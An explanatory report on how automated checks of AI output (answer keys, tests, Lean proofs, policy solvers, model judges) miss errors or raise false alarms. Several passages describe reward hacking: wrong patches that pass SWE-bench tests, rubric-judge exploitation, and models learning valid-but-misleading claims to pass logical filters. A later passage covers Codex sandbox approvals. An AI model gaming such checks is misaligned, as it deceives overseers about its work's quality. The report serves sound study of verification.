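But if the instruction is to use no commas, and the response begins with "Sure, here is your letter" on its own line, the loose test removes that line, which contains the only comma, and passes the response. This pass is wrong if a program will send the whole response to a customer, but reasonable if a person will copy out only the letter. Each extra version gives a response another chance to pass, so the loose score can never be lower than the strict one. The gap between the two scores shows how much of a model's failure rate depends on which test is used.

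### When the key is wrong

If the answer key is wrong, even a perfect comparison will flag the right answer and pass a response that makes the same mistake as the key. A correct but incomplete key causes only false alarms. For example, if a problem asks for either of an equation's two solutions and the key lists only one, the check will flag a response that gives the other.

Wrong keys also change what a high score means. If 5 of the 100 keys in a test are wrong, a model that solves every problem scores 95. A model that scores 97 must have given at least two wrong answers that match the wrong keys, possibly because it saw the keys in training.

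Wrong references are fairly common, at least in older datasets. Gupta and Joshi report errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of judgments on individual steps of mathematical solutions. In *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang collected answers that a checker had rejected, to use as a set of wrong answers, and found that 16.4% were correct because the key was incomplete or the comparison had failed. They also found labelling errors in 62% of a sample of tasks where a model turns a question into a database query.

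These figures come from different kinds of task and can't be averaged, but they show a limit on how much a better comparison can achieve. Once a developer has removed the false alarms caused by full stops and fractions, the key itself may be the largest remaining source of error.

### Tests that are too weak or too narrow

A test suite runs a program on certain inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and every test uses positive numbers. A program that starts with 0 and replaces it whenever it finds a larger number passes all the tests. But for a list containing only −3 and −1, it returns 0 instead of −1. A pass shows only that the program works on the inputs in the tests, so weak tests cause misses.

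In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests. According to Gupta and Joshi, the models' pass rates fell by up to 19.3 to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts they had at each exercise. Many programs that earlier studies had counted as correct were therefore wrong, or at least failed on inputs that nobody had tried.

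Adding tests can also cause false alarms, unlike adding inputs to a consistency check that uses a hard constraint. The same constraint applies to every new input, but each new test needs its own expected result. Whoever writes the test may get that result wrong or require something the task doesn't. Suppose the task is to find two numbers in a list that add up to 9, and the test accepts only "2, 7". A program that returns "7, 2" fails, although the task didn't specify an order.

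Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* gives an idea of how often this happens. The original tests for MBPP, another set of Python exercises, passed 15.3% of the sampled programs that an extended set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of these disputed programs were wrong, and the extended tests had rejected the others by mistake. Assuming that the extended tests were always right would therefore have overestimated the original tests' misses by a factor of about two.

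In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan studied SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source projects for models to fix. An automated attacker looked for patches that were known to be wrong but passed the project's tests. It found one for 18.4% of the sampled tasks with a single attempt and for 28.5% with repeated attempts. These figures measure how many tasks have tests that an attacker can get a wrong patch past, not the rate at which models produce such patches by accident, which is probably much lower.

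Rajan also had a language model write extra tests to close the gaps. Of these tests, 61.9% were defective and rejected even the reference patch, the fix that the benchmark treats as correct. Running new tests before accepting them solves much of this problem. Rajan repaired 9 of 11 vulnerable tasks for $3.60 using a procedure that included this step.

Running the tests on the reference patch can catch only some false alarms. It makes tests that reject the reference patch easy to find and discard, but it misses tests that accept that patch and reject every other correct one. This is a particular risk when the tests are based on the reference patch itself, for example if they look for the exact name of a function that the patch happened to create. To find these tests, a developer needs several correct solutions that work in different ways.

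### What a proof checker certifies

A formal proof can cover every input. Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. If the kernel accepts a proof that a function returns the largest number in any non-empty list, that proof also covers lists with only negative numbers.

As Gupta and Joshi point out, the kernel certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement expresses what people meant. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. Someone who overlooks this might write the statement "if a − b = 0, then a = b", which is true of ordinary numbers but false of Lean's natural numbers when a = 3 and b = 5. A model that has to prove the statement will fail however good its mathematics is, and the benchmark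 will score this as the model's failure.

A statement can also be too easy to prove. If its author accidentally includes an assumption that no number satisfies, such as that a natural number is less than zero, every conclusion follows from it. The kernel will correctly accept a proof, but the proof won't show whether the intended claim is true.

Both errors occur in practice. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman used automatic checkers to audit five collections of Lean problems and reported 4,833 findings. Some were statements with no content or loopholes in the testing software, which raise models' scores, and others were unprovable statements, which lower them. A test program has such a loophole if it looks only for error messages. It would accept an empty proof, because Lean lets a programmer put a placeholder where a proof should be and responds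 with only a warning.

Only 398 of the 4,833 findings, about 8%, came with a mechanical proof that something was wrong. The rest may include false alarms from the automatic checkers.

The danger grows when a language model writes the formal statement, because no one may have compared it with the original problem. Gupta and Joshi cite *JURY-RL*, in which Chen and colleagues had a system translate answers into Lean and then try to prove them. Its precision was 84.5%, so more than one in seven of the answers it accepted were wrong despite having a proof. The translation is probably the cause, since Lean's kernel very rarely accepts a faulty proof.

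*Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) presents a similar method for deciding whether a program meets its specification. The method abstains if it can't support its verdict with a proof, and 92% of the verdicts it does give are right. A language model that had to give a verdict on every program was right on 72% of 206 programs. It rejected 56 of the 103 correct programs and accepted 2 of the 103 incorrect ones. The comparison favours the first method because it can abstain on hard cases. Still, its verdicts come with evidence that a person can check, unlike the language model's.

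### Translating instructions into code

Most instructions and policies are in ordinary language, so a logical check has to begin with a translation. Su and colleagues built a tool, NSVIF, that uses a language model for this. The model splits an instruction into separate requirements and writes a formula that combines them. It also writes code to test requirements such as word count, and judges others, such as tone, itself. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, then combines the results. The formula does not distinguish between hard and soft constraints, so a doubtful verdict on tone can fail an output as easily as a missing keyword.

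They tested NSVIF on 820 short texts, 429 of which broke their instructions. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the model, NSVIF passed 23 of the 429 bad texts (5.4%) and flagged 18 of the 391 good ones (4.6%). When they simply asked GPT-4.1 whether each text followed its instructions, it flagged only 2 good texts but passed 347 bad ones. One reason is that it tended to estimate word counts instead of counting. (Su and colleagues call the misses "false positives" and use them to measure soundness.)

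All 23 misses occurred because GPT-4.1 changed the text while copying it for the program that tests it, and the program correctly found that the changed version met the requirement. Passing the original text directly between programs, without going through a model, should prevent this error. Most of the 18 false alarms were harder to avoid, since 12 came from the model's verdicts on tone and topic. Another four occurred when the model failed to write a working program and NSVIF used the model's own verdict instead.

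A weak translator can make this approach worse than not using it. With the smaller model GPT-4o-mini, NSVIF flagged about three quarters of the good texts. The model confused the two kinds of requirement in 508 of the 820 instructions. For example, it might test whether a text was about education by writing a program that looked for the word "education".

Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration*, describe the same shift in a simpler setting, a system that reads a Sudoku from images of digits and passes it to a solver. The solver's result always obeys the rules for the digits it receives. If the image reader mistakes a 1 for a 7, the solver either solves a different puzzle correctly or finds no solution.

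### Checking answers against a company's policy

Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests whether a chatbot's answers follow from a company's written policy. A language model first translates the policy into logical rules, which people can review and correct. When the chatbot answers a customer, several models translate the conversation into facts and a conclusion. The service approves the answer only if the translations agree and a solver shows that the conclusion follows from the rules and facts. Any other result counts as a flag in the figures below.

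*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives an example of why a solver can help. A senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, when admission is $37.50. Seniors get 40% off, but every discount carries a $10 fee, and there is a 10% tax. The total is $35.75, so a chatbot answers that the senior does not have enough money.

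But visitors can also buy credits at 60 cents each, and each credit covers $1 of the price. Using credits reduces the senior discount to 25%, so the price before tax becomes $38.13. The visitor buys 15 credits for $9 and pays the remaining $23.13 in cash. With tax, the total is $35.34, six cents less than the visitor has. Two versions of Anthropic's Claude approved the chatbot's wrong answer. The service didn't approve that answer because the solver found the combination with credits.

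Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in another version of the same paper, report that the service exceeds 99% soundness, but they use the word in a different sense from this report. An and colleagues define it as one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. This measures how few bad answers pass but doesn't count false alarms, so a service that approved nothing would have 100% soundness. Like accuracy, it can also be high for a useless check. If only 1% of a chatbot's answers were wrong, approving every answer would give 99% soundness.

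An and colleagues ran 563 question-and-answer pairs three times each, which gave 1,689 decisions. Of these, 558 were on invalid answers.

| Method | Bad answers approved | Good answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Service, all three translations agree | 10 of 558 (1.8%) | 962 of 1,131 (85.1%) |
| Service, two of three agree | 14 (2.5%) | 940 (83.1%) |
| Service, one translation | 27 (4.8%) | 814 (72.0%) |
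| Model judge, three votes, all agree | 30 (5.4%) | 765 (67.6%) |

At its strictest setting, the service misses few bad answers but flags more than five in six good ones. An and colleagues defend this choice. If a chatbot wrongly promises a customer a loan at 0% interest, the company may be in trouble, whereas a flagged answer can go back to the model for revision or on to an employee. That is reasonable if the company can afford the revisions and the employees. But the check is a poor test of whether an answer is wrong. In this sample, 64% of its flags were on good answers, and the share would be higher if most of the chatbot's answers were right.

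With a single translation, the service has slightly fewer misses than the model judge and slightly more false alarms. So on this dataset the solver alone gives no clear advantage, and most of the reduction in misses comes from requiring the translations to agree. The comparison may be unfair to the service, because nobody had corrected its rules. An and colleagues created most of the bad answers mechanically, for instance by removing a condition or changing a yes to a no, and real chatbots may make different mistakes.

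A better translation of the policy can reduce both errors at once, which changing the threshold cannot do. An and colleagues tested this with the refund policy of the airline Ryanair. The automatic translation included a rule that passengers get no refund if their flight operated without them. It left out a later exception for passengers who were denied boarding, so the service reported that a correct answer about denied boarding contradicted the policy. The chess and athletics rules had the same problem with overlooked exceptions, but here the model wrote the rule.

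After several hours of corrections by hand, the service approved 20 of the 44 good answers, up from 11, and none of the 18 bad answers, down from 2. The sample is too small to show that the service no longer approves bad answers. A service that approved 10% of bad answers would reject all 18 about 15% of the time. The people making the corrections had also seen about two thirds of the test questions. But the increase in good answers approved is large enough to suggest that the corrections were worth the effort.

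A review can also introduce errors. In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) prove that their guard for AI agents allows no action that its reviewed rules forbid, if its inputs are accurate. But in one experiment, 164 of the 1,702 actions it stopped broke no rules except two that were stricter than the written policy.

### Answers that are valid but misleading

Even when a statement is translated perfectly, what it logically implies can differ from what people take from it. *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) gives examples of claims that follow from a true statement but would mislead most readers. Suppose the only verified fact is that tariffs for France will go up 10%.

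| Claim | Why it follows | What people tend to infer |
|---|---|---|
| "Tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%" | "A or B" is true whenever A is | Other countries may face higher tariffs |
| "If interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up 10%" | In standard logic, "if B, then A" is true whenever A is | A cut in interest rates would prevent the increase |
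| "It is possible that tariffs for France will go up 10%" | Whatever will happen is possible | It may not happen |

The verified fact supports none of the inferences in the last column, but a fact-checker based on logic would still pass all three claims.

The second kind of misunderstanding could easily arise in customer service. Suppose an airline refunds any flight delayed by at least five hours, and a chatbot writes, "If your flight was delayed by eight hours, you can get a refund." The answer passes the check because it follows from the policy, but a customer whose flight was six hours late may conclude that there is no refund and give up. The pass is correct if the airline wants only answers that are true under the policy, but it is a miss if the airline wants customers to know their rights.

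One reply that Chan and colleagues consider is that people who spread misinformation don't need such careful wording, because a plain false claim is more persuasive. They answer that a model trained to get past a logical filter could learn to exploit these misses by producing claims that are valid but misleading. Another reply is to show users the derivation and let them judge, but they doubt that many users would read it or notice the problem. Both answers are plausible, but Chan and colleagues don't measure how often such misleading claims occur, so it is hard to say how much they matter compared with ordinary translation errors.

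Their own proposal is to have a language model list what readers would probably infer from a claim, test each inference with logic, and lower the claim's score for every inference that doesn't follow. This would catch the claim about France and other countries. It would also raise false alarms, for a reason they give when arguing against adding further conditions to a logical test. People naturally infer from "it is possible that the Fed will raise interest rates" that it is also possible that the Fed won't, and they are usually right to, although this doesn't follow logically. A chatbot that repeated the verified statement word for word would therefore lose points.

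## Using a language model as the check, and combining checks

No program can reliably decide whether medical advice is safe, or list what readers would infer from a claim. In such cases, developers often use a language model as the check and call it a *judge*. A judge can handle answers in any wording, but it makes both kinds of error, and its errors are harder to predict than a program's.

### What the judge has to work with

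The easiest job for a judge is to compare a response with a reference answer. The judge's prompt contains the question, the response and the reference answer, and the judge decides whether the two answers agree. If the reference answer is "2 < x < 5" and the response gives the interval (2, 5), a rule-based checker may treat them as different, while a model will probably recognize that they are the same.

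If there is no single right answer, the developer can write a *rubric*, a list of criteria that the judge applies one at a time. For a question about chest pain, the rubric might give five points for telling the person to call an ambulance and one for avoiding jargon. A program then adds up the points. As Gupta and Joshi point out, a better judge doesn't fix a bad rubric. If the rubric leaves out something important, the check can fail even when the judge applies every criterion correctly.

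A judge with neither a reference nor a rubric has to work out for itself whether the response is right. In *Variation in Verification*, which Gupta and Joshi cite, Zhou and colleagues found that such a judge caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's, probably because a strong model's mistakes are more convincing. The judge also rejected 49.0% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of the problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. It therefore did worst on strong models and hard questions, where people are least able to check the answers themselves.

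### From a score to a flag

Many judges give a score, and the developer chooses a threshold below which the check flags the output. Suppose a judge scores 100 bad and 100 acceptable outputs from 1 to 5.

| Score | Bad outputs | Acceptable outputs | Recall if the check flags this score and below | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 | 40% | 1% |
| 2 | 25 | 4 | 65% | 5% |
| 3 | 15 | 10 | 80% | 15% |
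| 4 | 12 | 25 | 92% | 40% |
| 5 | 8 | 60 | 100% | 100% |

The *ROC curve* (for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from radar) plots recall on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis. It starts at the bottom left, where the check flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. It climbs steeply at first and then flattens out, because each increase in the threshold adds fewer genuine flags and more false alarms. A judge that assigned scores at random would produce a straight diagonal line.

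Changing the threshold only moves the check along this curve. To improve recall without adding false alarms, the developer needs a better judge, a better prompt or more information for the judge, any of which can raise the curve.

The best threshold depends on the base rate. If 200 of 10,000 outputs are bad, flagging only those that score 1 catches 80 bad outputs and raises 98 false alarms. Also flagging those that score 2 catches another 50 but raises 392 more false alarms, about eight for each extra bad output caught. Adding those that score 3 raises about 33 false alarms for each extra bad output caught. A developer should flag the 2s if a miss does more than eight times as much harm as a false alarm, and the 3s only if it does more than 33 times as much.

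A judge that answers only yes or no gives a single point instead of a curve. The developer can turn its answers into a score by running it several times, with some randomness, and counting the yes answers.

### How often judges are wrong

According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues found that a model judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16.2% of the right ones. The rule-based checker did better on both counts, accepting none of the wrong answers and rejecting 10.4% of the right ones. The model verifier in Cai and colleagues' training experiments has only 1.5 billion parameters, so these rates may not apply to large models.

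Some judges reject right answers more often than they accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite an example from *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), a paper on training with unreliable rewards. AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical solutions, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The wrong answers were artificially corrupted, which may have made them easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes.

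The table applies these rates to 1,000 answers, of which 300 are wrong.

| Check | Wrong answers passed | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge on MATH-500 | 101 | 113 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 6 | 274 |
| Rule-based checker on MATH-500 | 0 | 73 |

The table doesn't show which of the two models is the better judge, because they were tested on different answers and each pair of error rates is only one point on a trade-off curve. For example, AceMath-7B-RM produces a score, so a more lenient threshold would make it reject fewer right answers and accept more wrong ones.

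The rule-based checker's good result is specific to mathematics. On general science questions, such checkers reject a far larger share of correct answers, so a language model judge may well be better there.

Judges seem to wrongly accept responses more often than they wrongly reject them. Gupta and Joshi cite *CompassVerifier*, by Liu and colleagues, where most of the responses that verifiers disagreed on were wrong, so the verifiers that accepted them were usually mistaken. But AceMath-7B-RM is an exception, so a developer can't assume that any particular judge leans this way.

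Rubric judges also tend to accept too much. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weak judge's verdicts with those of a panel of stronger models. The judge had a miss rate of 10.3% and a false-alarm rate of 6.8% on medical rubrics, and rates of 19.8% and 4.4% on scientific ones. The true rates may be higher, because the study treated the panel's verdicts as correct and so didn't count mistakes that the judge shared with the panel.

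Stronger judges also struggle with criteria that are hard to apply. *RubricEval*, by Pan and colleagues, tested 18 judges on rubric items with disputed verdicts. On the harder half, the judges' balanced accuracy ranged from 55.65% to 84.81%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad cases flagged and the share of good cases passed, so guessing would score 50%.

### The cost of forbidding misses

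A developer who worries mostly about misses might want a judge that never passes a wrong step. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) shows how serious the drawbacks can be while the judge is still learning what counts as wrong. The paper calls accepting a wrong step a "soundness mistake" (a miss, in the terms used here) and rejecting a correct step a "completeness mistake" (a false alarm).

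In one theoretical setup, a learner has a list of $n$ candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect, but doesn't know which one. In each round, the learner sees a solution written out in steps and either passes it or names the first wrong step. An expert then gives the correct verdict, and the learner crosses off every candidate that got it wrong.

If the learner is allowed to make both kinds of mistake, it can follow the majority of the remaining candidates. Whenever the majority is wrong, the learner can rule out at least half of them. Starting with $n$ candidates, it makes at most $\log_2 n$ mistakes, so a million candidates lead to at most 19.

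A learner that must never miss an error has to flag a step if even one remaining candidate rejects it, because that candidate might be the perfect one. This means it can't follow the majority. Suppose there are $n$ possible solutions, only one of them is wrong, and each candidate rejects a different one. The learner has to flag every new solution it sees. Each false alarm rules out only one candidate, so there can be $n - 1$ false alarms before the learner knows which solution is wrong.

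If the learner is allowed one miss in this example, it can pass every solution until the expert reports a miss, which identifies the wrong solution. The learner makes one mistake in total instead of up to 999,999.

The saving is smaller for other lists of candidates, but there is still a general limit. If the learner may miss at most $k$ errors, Balcan and colleagues show that it can keep its total number of mistakes, of both kinds, to the largest $m$ for which

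$$\sum_{i=0}^{k+1} \binom{m}{i} \le n.$$

For a million candidates, this gives:

| Misses allowed | Limit on all mistakes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 18 or more | 19 |

Forbidding misses doesn't always lead to this many false alarms. In a river-crossing puzzle, where a farmer may not leave certain items together, the learner can start by rejecting every move that the puzzle doesn't explicitly allow. Each false alarm teaches it one more legal move, so the number of false alarms is at most the number of legal moves, which is no more than the logarithm of the number of candidates.

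Balcan and colleagues prove the near-linear bound only for learners that may not miss errors, but the example also works in reverse. If every candidate accepts a different solution and rejects the rest, a learner that may never raise a false alarm must accept each new solution and can miss $n - 1$ errors.

The theorem doesn't predict how an actual judge will perform, since real judges don't learn from a list that contains a perfect verifier. But it is a good reason to be wary of demanding zero misses, because allowing one or two during learning can prevent a huge number of false alarms. Balcan and colleagues still consider misses the more harmful error in step-by-step reasoning, because later steps build on whatever the verifier accepts, while after a false alarm the system can try again.

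### Combining independent checks

Running a second check can also change the balance between the two errors. Suppose two checks each have 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, like check B at the start, and err independently. This means that among bad outputs, a miss by one check doesn't change the chance that the other misses, and the same holds for false alarms among acceptable outputs.

If the combined check flags an output when either check does, it misses a bad output only when both checks miss it, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. But an acceptable output must pass both checks, which happens 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time, so the false-alarm rate is 9.75%.

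If the combined check flags an output only when *both* checks do, recall is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and the false-alarm rate is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. The table shows the results for 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are bad.

| When the check flags | Recall | False-alarm rate | Genuine flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 90% | 5% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Either of two | 99% | 9.75% | 198 | about 956 | 17% |
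| Both of two | 81% | 0.25% | 162 | about 25 | 87% |

One flag multiplies the odds that an output is bad by 18, and two independent flags multiply them by 18 × 18 = 324, which is why precision rises so much when both checks must flag an output.

Combining three independent checks can reduce both kinds of error at once. If the combined check flags an output when at least two of the three do, recall is 97.2% and the false-alarm rate is about 0.7%, both better than for a single check.

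A rubric can also act as a combination of checks. If a response has to meet every criterion, the check flags it whenever the judge finds one unmet, so longer rubrics produce more false alarms. The weak medical judge wrongly rejected 6.8% of the criteria that a response met. With ten criteria and independent errors, it would flag about half of the responses that met all ten ($1 - 0.932^{10} \approx 51\%$). Requiring only a minimum total score avoids many of these false alarms, but a response can then pass without meeting an essential criterion.

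### Judges that make the same mistakes

Language models often fail on the same outputs, so adding judges helps much less than this arithmetic suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 pairs, Kohli compared the models' answers with the majority view of 100 people.

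The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always err together. A formula from survey statistics turns the correlation $\phi$ and the number of judges $k$ into a number of effective votes:

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18.$$

By this measure, nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the equivalent number of independent judges above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

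If two checks each flag a share $p$ of some group of outputs, and their flags have correlation $\phi$, the share flagged by both is $p^2 + \phi\,p(1-p)$. Applying the same correlation of 0.391 to the pair of checks above assumes that it holds separately among bad outputs and among acceptable ones, which Kohli did not measure.

| When the check flags | Recall, independent | Recall, correlated | False alarms, independent | False alarms, correlated |
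|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 99% | 95.5% | 9.75% | 7.9% |
| Both of two | 81% | 84.5% | 0.25% | 2.1% |

Under the "either" rule, the share of missed errors rises from 1% to 4.5%. Under the "both" rule, false alarms become about eight times as common, and precision at a 2% base rate falls from 87% to 45%. A flag from the second judge now multiplies the odds of an error by about 2.2 instead of 18. The majority rule for three checks also loses most of its advantage over a single check. In the beta-binomial, a standard statistical model of correlated votes, it has 91.9% recall and a 3.9% false-alarm rate.

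Unanimous agreement among judges is also weaker evidence than it looks. In Kohli's main test, all nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But a developer needs pairs with known right answers to find out which judge is best. Without them, the developer might pick an average judge, and the nine judges averaged only 67.5% on the main dataset. A panel can therefore still protect against a bad choice.

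Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable answers that most of the 100 people didn't choose. But ambiguity can't explain most of the correlation. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges still had only 2.67 effective votes. They had 1.99 on RewardBench, where the task is to pick the better of two responses and the right choices are fixed in advance.

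Choosing models from different companies didn't help much. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation (0.603) was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Kohli also tried other ways of combining the votes, such as giving more weight to accurate judges. The reliable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent votes would have achieved.

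Some of the evidence on combining votes is positive. In *CARE*, which Gupta and Joshi cite, Zhao and colleagues estimate what the judges' errors have in common and correct for it, a method that beat majority voting on most benchmarks. Kohli's judges are no longer the newest models, and newer models' errors may be less alike, but a developer should measure that before relying on a panel.

### Running the exact check first

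An exact program and a language model probably share fewer weaknesses than two language models do. A stray full stop may cause an error in the program but not in the model. A program that compares numbers is also unaffected by persuasive arguments, which may mislead the model. Combining the two is therefore promising, and running the program first also saves money.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, use this order for mathematics. A rule-based checker compares each answer with the key. Its acceptances are final, but when it rejects an answer, a small language model checks the answer against the question and the key to determine whether the rejection was a mistake. The model has 1.5 billion parameters and outputs only "True" or "False", so using it during training adds just 6% to the running time. They also tried a version that reasons before it answers, but found it too slow to be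 practical.

The combined check flags an answer only when the rule-based checker and the language model both reject it. It can therefore have fewer false alarms than the checker alone, but never fewer misses, because only the answers the checker rejects go to the model. It may have more misses, since the model can overturn a correct rejection.

That risk can be large. The rule-based checker on MATH-500 rejected every wrong answer, so every wrong answer would go to the model, and the combined check would have the same miss rate as the model alone. If the MATH-500 judge were the second check and the two checks' errors were independent, false alarms among 1,000 answers, 300 of them wrong, would fall from 73 to about 12, but misses would rise from 0 to 101. A model that accepted only 2% of wrong answers would add 6 misses, which many developers would tolerate in exchange for 61 fewer false alarms.

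The TinyV results don't settle which case applies because, as Gupta and Joshi note, the model's miss rate is unreported. Xu and colleagues did check the labels used to train it. They counted a rejected answer as right only if two larger models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini, both accepted it. They then read 200 of these answers and found one that was wrong. But they didn't report a similar check of the answers that one or both models turned down, so their estimate that 38.5% of the rejected answers were right may be too low.

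The model should review whichever of the program's verdicts are less reliable. Rule-based answer checkers rarely pass a wrong answer, so it makes sense to send the model only the answers they reject. If a check is sound, its flags are always correct, so the model should review the outputs it passes. The combined check then flags an output if either part does, which reduces misses but adds the model's false alarms.

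If bad outputs are rare, running the program first reduces the number of outputs the model must read much less in this second arrangement. Check A from the start of the report, which is sound but has only 30% recall, flags 60 of 10,000 outputs and would leave 9,940 for the model to read. In the first arrangement, a checker that caught all 200 bad outputs and wrongly flagged 10.4% of the rest would send the model only the outputs it flagged, about 1,220.

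## Reviewing what the checks flag

A check that raises false alarms can still be useful if somebody reviews its flags before anyone acts on them. Fluri and colleagues expect that developers may need this arrangement as models improve, because errors will become rarer and checks that use only hard constraints may catch too few of them. Developers could then relax the constraints, accept some false alarms, and have people or "trustworthy models" decide which flags are genuine. But reviewing also takes more work when errors are rarer.

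### The cost of reading flags

Suppose a person needs six minutes to decide whether a flag is genuine. Check A from the start of the report raised 60 flags on 10,000 outputs, which would take 6 hours to review. Check B raised 670, which would take 67 hours. B finds 120 more errors than A for 61 more hours of work, or about half an hour per extra error.

That assumes 200 bad outputs. With only 10, reviewing B's flags would still take 51 hours, or more than five and a half hours for each of the nine errors found. The plan therefore takes the most human time per error found in the situation Fluri and colleagues have in mind, unless models do much of the reviewing.

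Now suppose a model reads B's 670 flags first. It keeps 95% of the genuine ones and dismisses 80% of the false alarms, and people read only the flags it keeps.

| | Check A | Check B | Check B with a model reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags that people read | 60 | 670 | 269 |
| Genuine flags among them | 60 (100%) | 180 (27%) | 171 (64%) |
| Hours of reading | 6 | 67 | 27 |
| Minutes per error found | 6 | 22 | 9 |
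| Recall | 30% | 90% | 85.5% |

The model saves 40 hours, but nine of the 401 flags it dismisses are genuine. So about 2.2% of the outputs that B flagged and the model dismissed are bad, which is close to the 2% base rate before any check. Only 0.2% of the outputs that B passed are bad, so it makes sense for a reviewer with time left over to check the dismissed flags first.

The table's figures also depend on people judging every flag correctly. If tired readers wrongly dismiss a tenth of B's genuine flags, recall falls to 81%, below the recall with the model reviewer and attentive readers. The model reviewer makes up for the nine genuine flags it loses if the shorter list stops people from overlooking one genuine flag in twenty.

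### What false alarms do to reviewers

Coverity, a company that sells a tool for finding bugs in code, found that customers started to ignore the tool when more than about 30% of its reports were false. Customers who had lost trust also dismissed complicated but real errors as false alarms, which lowered their trust further. The first few reports mattered most, and if the first three or so were false, people tended to dismiss the whole tool.

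Coverity therefore aimed for less than 20% false reports from its established checks. It also dropped some checks whose reports were hard to explain, because customers treated an error they didn't understand as a false alarm. These percentages come from commercial experience, not an experiment, but they suggest that few people would keep reading B's flags, 73% of which are false. Even with the model reviewer, 36% of the flags people see are false. To get below 30%, the model would have to dismiss about 85% of the false alarms instead of 80%.

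*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes Google's three failed attempts to introduce FindBugs, a tool that looks for suspicious patterns in Java code. During one week in 2009, hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 of its warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings but fixed only 16%. Many of the warnings were about real bugs that weren't important enough to fix, so even a sound check can waste reviewers' time.

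Google's developers now count an *effective false positive* whenever someone sees a warning and takes no useful action. This includes correct warnings that nobody understands and excludes mistaken ones that lead someone to tidy up the code. One check, for example, flagged calls that passed too many arguments to a text-formatting function. About once a week, somebody wrongly reported that the check was mistaken. The function accepted only one kind of placeholder, and the programmers were using others. The reports stopped when the team added to the message which kind the function accepted.

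Google's tolerance for false alarms depends on what a flag does. A check that stops code from compiling must have no effective false positives, while one that only adds a comment during code review may have up to 10%, because authors expect to weigh such comments before acting on them. Reviewers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful" on each comment, and Google switches off an analyser when its "Not useful" clicks exceed 10% of its "Please fix" clicks. In early 2018 there were about 250 "Not useful" clicks a day against 5,000 "Please fix" clicks, or 5%. This ratio leaves out comments that people ignored without clicking either button.

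False alarms also build up when a check runs repeatedly on the same material. Chou (2005), in *False positives over time*, points out that developers fix the real defects and leave the false alarms in place. If someone corrects all 180 bad outputs that B found and reruns B without adding new outputs, every flag will be one of the same 490 false alarms. Recording each dismissal prevents this, but an old dismissal can hide a new error if someone later changes the output.

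Frequent requests for approval can waste users' time and, worse, lead them to weaken the safeguards. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment on the user's computer, and asks permission before doing anything outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some users responded by turning the restrictions off. Others approved commands without understanding them, and a "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI had approved all commands beginning with "python" in advance, which is close to having no restrictions because a Python program can do almost anything.

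OpenAI addressed this by having a second model review the requests. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed permission. The reviewing model approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, so users handled only three requests instead of 720.

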